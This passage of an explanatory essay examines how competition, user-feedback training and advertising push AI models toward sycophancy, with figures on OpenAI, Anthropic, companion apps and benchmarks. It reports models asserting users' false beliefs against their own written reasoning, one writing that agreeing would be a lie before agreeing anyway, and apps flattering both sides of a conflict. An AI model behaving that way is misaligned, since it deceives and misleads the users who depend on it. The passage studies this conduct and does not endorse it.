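OpenAI (2026) writes that feedback from the minority of subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which also let users control how warm and enthusiastic the assistant was. After making these changes, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

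That figure understates demand because only paying customers could choose a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) explains. If 5 percent of 800 million users paid, the 800,000 people who chose GPT-4o would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. At $20 a month each, they would bring in $192 million a year.

OpenAI may have expected most GPT-4o users to accept GPT-5.2 as a replacement, or it may have wanted to reduce its legal risk. Some users did not accept GPT-5.2. GPT-4o remained available to outside developers, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who were recreating it for themselves.

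### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

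Turley's message shows that he, as head of the product, thought the safer version was losing ground, as one would expect from the argument against restraint. He may have misjudged the cause, however, because some users may have switched to make images rather than to find a more flattering assistant. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* cites Google's figures that its Gemini assistant grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, after Google released an image generator.

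OpenAI's own research also suggests that the goal of more daily users is risky. With researchers at MIT, the company had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. However, loneliness might cause heavy use rather than result from it, and a company can gain daily users by getting occasional visitors to return, without anyone using the product for hours. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful, which they can, but HH had also scored well on return visits.

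On December 1, Altman declared a "code red." Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay other projects, including advertising. He wanted to improve it partly through "better use of user signals." *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Magzter, reports that this meant relying more on data such as users' one-click ratings rather than professional evaluations. The article links an earlier shift toward this feedback to both GPT-4o's sycophancy and a significant rise in daily use. Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the approach.

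Seven months after OpenAI blamed user feedback for a failed update, competition had pushed it back toward user feedback. But by then the company had promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance. User ratings also help a developer find wrong answers, and a model trained on them needn't become more flattering if other signals penalize flattery strongly enough. The code red was partly about capability, since Altman's memo also promised a new reasoning model ahead of Google's.

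ChatGPT's audience grew more slowly after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in late April 2025 and 700 million by early August, an increase of about 10 percent a month. The Information reported 910 million in early 2026, which implies growth of about 5 percent a month after August. OpenAI had hoped for a billion by the end of 2025.

The Information traces the slowdown to GPT-5's release, when users complained of a colder personality and a smaller improvement in ability than expected. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth recovered with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at workplace tasks. Warmth and ability changed together both times, so the figures can't show which one users cared about. In early 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is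 growing again, plans new model this week*. At that rate, it would reach 2.75 billion weekly users in about a year, but OpenAI had forecast to investors that it would reach that total in 2030, so the company evidently didn't expect the faster growth to last.

### Advertising

In theory, a service that sells advertising has the most to gain from keeping people online, but a subscription business can also chase return visits, at least while it is trying to grow. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update and set its goal for daily users before it had sold any ads in ChatGPT. Virginia Business reported during the code red that the company earned money from ChatGPT through subscriptions, although most people used the free version. Free users can become subscribers later, and a large audience impresses investors.

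OpenAI introduced ads on its Free and low-priced Go plans in February 2026 (ChatAI, *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift*, 2026). When it announced in January that ads were coming, it said that they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it wouldn't sell conversations to advertisers and that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Customers can see whether an ad is labeled, but they can't check the company's goals. OpenAI could also keep its promise about time spent and still optimize for how often people return.

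In *Claude is a space to think*, published on February 4, 2026, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that advertising would create a reason to maximize how long people use Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The post gives the example of a user with trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

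The constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude is more direct about influence, saying that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. This is close to a policy against cultivating influence, but a written policy doesn't establish how the model behaves.

The ad-free pledge cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI. If ads brought in $10 per user each year, a company with 900 million users would give up $9 billion a year by refusing them, while one with 20 million would give up $200 million. Anthropic says it earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions, so keeping ads out of its consumer app puts little of its revenue at risk.

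Anthropic also used its pledge to keep Claude ad-free to attract customers. It announced the policy alongside its Super Bowl commercial, and Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that advertising could become the main difference between AI brands. The absence of ads is easier to market than the absence of flattery because anyone can see it. Claude became more popular after the game, but this may have been due to the publicity of a Super Bowl commercial rather than the pledge itself.

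Anthropic's growth is poor evidence that users reward restraint, because much of it comes from coding and sales to businesses. A company choosing a programming assistant may not consider whether it flatters people in personal conversations. The pledge also isn't permanent, and Anthropic has promised only to be open about its reasons if it has to revisit the policy. It dropped its unconditional pledge to pause unsafe development in the same month.

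### Companion products

Companion apps sell emotional attachment. Replika, which lets people create an AI friend, ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, users' attachment made the new charge hard to refuse, and distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

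Some OpenAI employees considered it too risky to supply Replika, while others thought adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI showed restraint as a supplier, but it was then a research company with no consumer chatbot to promote. In October 2025, with ChatGPT under competitive pressure, OpenAI announced that it would allow adults to have erotic conversations. It was still working on a version for adults in January 2026.

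Competition is one explanation for the reversal. OpenAI says it had reduced the mental health risks and wanted to treat adults like adults. Both explanations may be true, since a company under competitive pressure has more reason to decide that a risk is under control.

Other firms entered the companion market. xAI, for example, added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025, including a flirtatious character called Ani. One provider's refusal to sell companionship may therefore do little to reduce its availability. Ani's release alone doesn't show how many users xAI gained.

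Lawsuits have made it more expensive for companies to let children become attached to their chatbots. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. A year later, the company announced it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. It gave up part of its audience in response to legal and public pressure, a step that competition for users wouldn't have led it to take.

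California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots from companies of any size, including small apps that the laws on frontier developers don't cover. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't prohibit companies from making adults emotionally attached to their chatbots.

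The distinction between companions and ordinary assistants is also unclear. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people, which is more than the total number of users of many companion apps.

### Which providers' models are most sycophantic

If competition strongly rewarded sycophancy, the most popular assistants should be among the most sycophantic. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared models from four large providers by having another AI model play a stubborn user. The simulated user believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, or took a stereotype for granted. It challenged the model being tested for up to 25 turns and adapted each argument to the last reply.

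A third AI model judged whether the assistant had collapsed, meaning that it asserted the user's mistaken belief as its own view. With 100 questions of each kind, the collapse rates were:

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
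| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The rates for false facts include a few cases (2 to 8 percent) in which the model didn't know the right answer to begin with. With only 100 questions, the differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after 25 turns are too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI's model did clearly better in the first five turns, which matter more for ordinary users because few people argue about a single fact for 25 turns.

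Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, so its own results could be biased. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

The models often gave in to users even though their written reasoning still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues found this in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analyzed where they could read the reasoning. In one case, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie, then agreed anyway. Emotional appeals were the users' most effective tactic, weakening the model's position in 44.3 percent of the turns that used them.

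OpenAI's good result suggests that its renewed use of user signals hadn't made its models unusually quick to give in to arguments by September 2026. But a model that holds firm on facts can still be sycophantic in other ways, such as by praising every business plan. Klem and Peters point to two earlier tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic when tested on agreement with users' factual claims, but the least when tested on how it responded to users' conduct in personal conflicts. Likewise, some of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues got critical feedback from Claude or Gemini on prompts that ChatGPT had praised.

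Results also depend on how researchers access a model. Most use an API, which developers use to connect a model to their own software, while the public uses apps that add hidden instructions and other features. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both APIs and apps. Their prompts were accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, including 1,000 conflicts told from each side. They counted a model as morally sycophantic if it sided with both parties to the same conflict.

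The apps were generally more sycophantic than the API. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high in the app. If 30 percent of API answers were sycophantic, that ratio would mean about 76 percent of app answers were. The instructions added in the apps may be partly responsible, since companies commonly design them to make conversations warm and engaging. The difference fits the idea that providers flatter more where they compete for consumers, but the apps and the API also differ in memory features and safety systems.

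DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on one measure, siding with both parties in 82.3 percent of conflicts through the API but 43 percent in the app. A business that chose its model based on API tests could therefore be wrong about which assistant flatters its employees least.

None of these rankings predicts which assistant people use. ChatGPT has the largest audience of the four, and OpenAI's model resisted pressure best in SPINE. Gemini gave in most often. Its audience had been growing quickly a year earlier, but Google was then offering a different model and a popular new image generator. With so few providers and so many other differences between them, it would be hard to detect whether flattery attracts users, even if the effect were moderate. If it were strong enough to outweigh price, ability and brand, a more sycophantic assistant would probably have a larger audience than ChatGPT.
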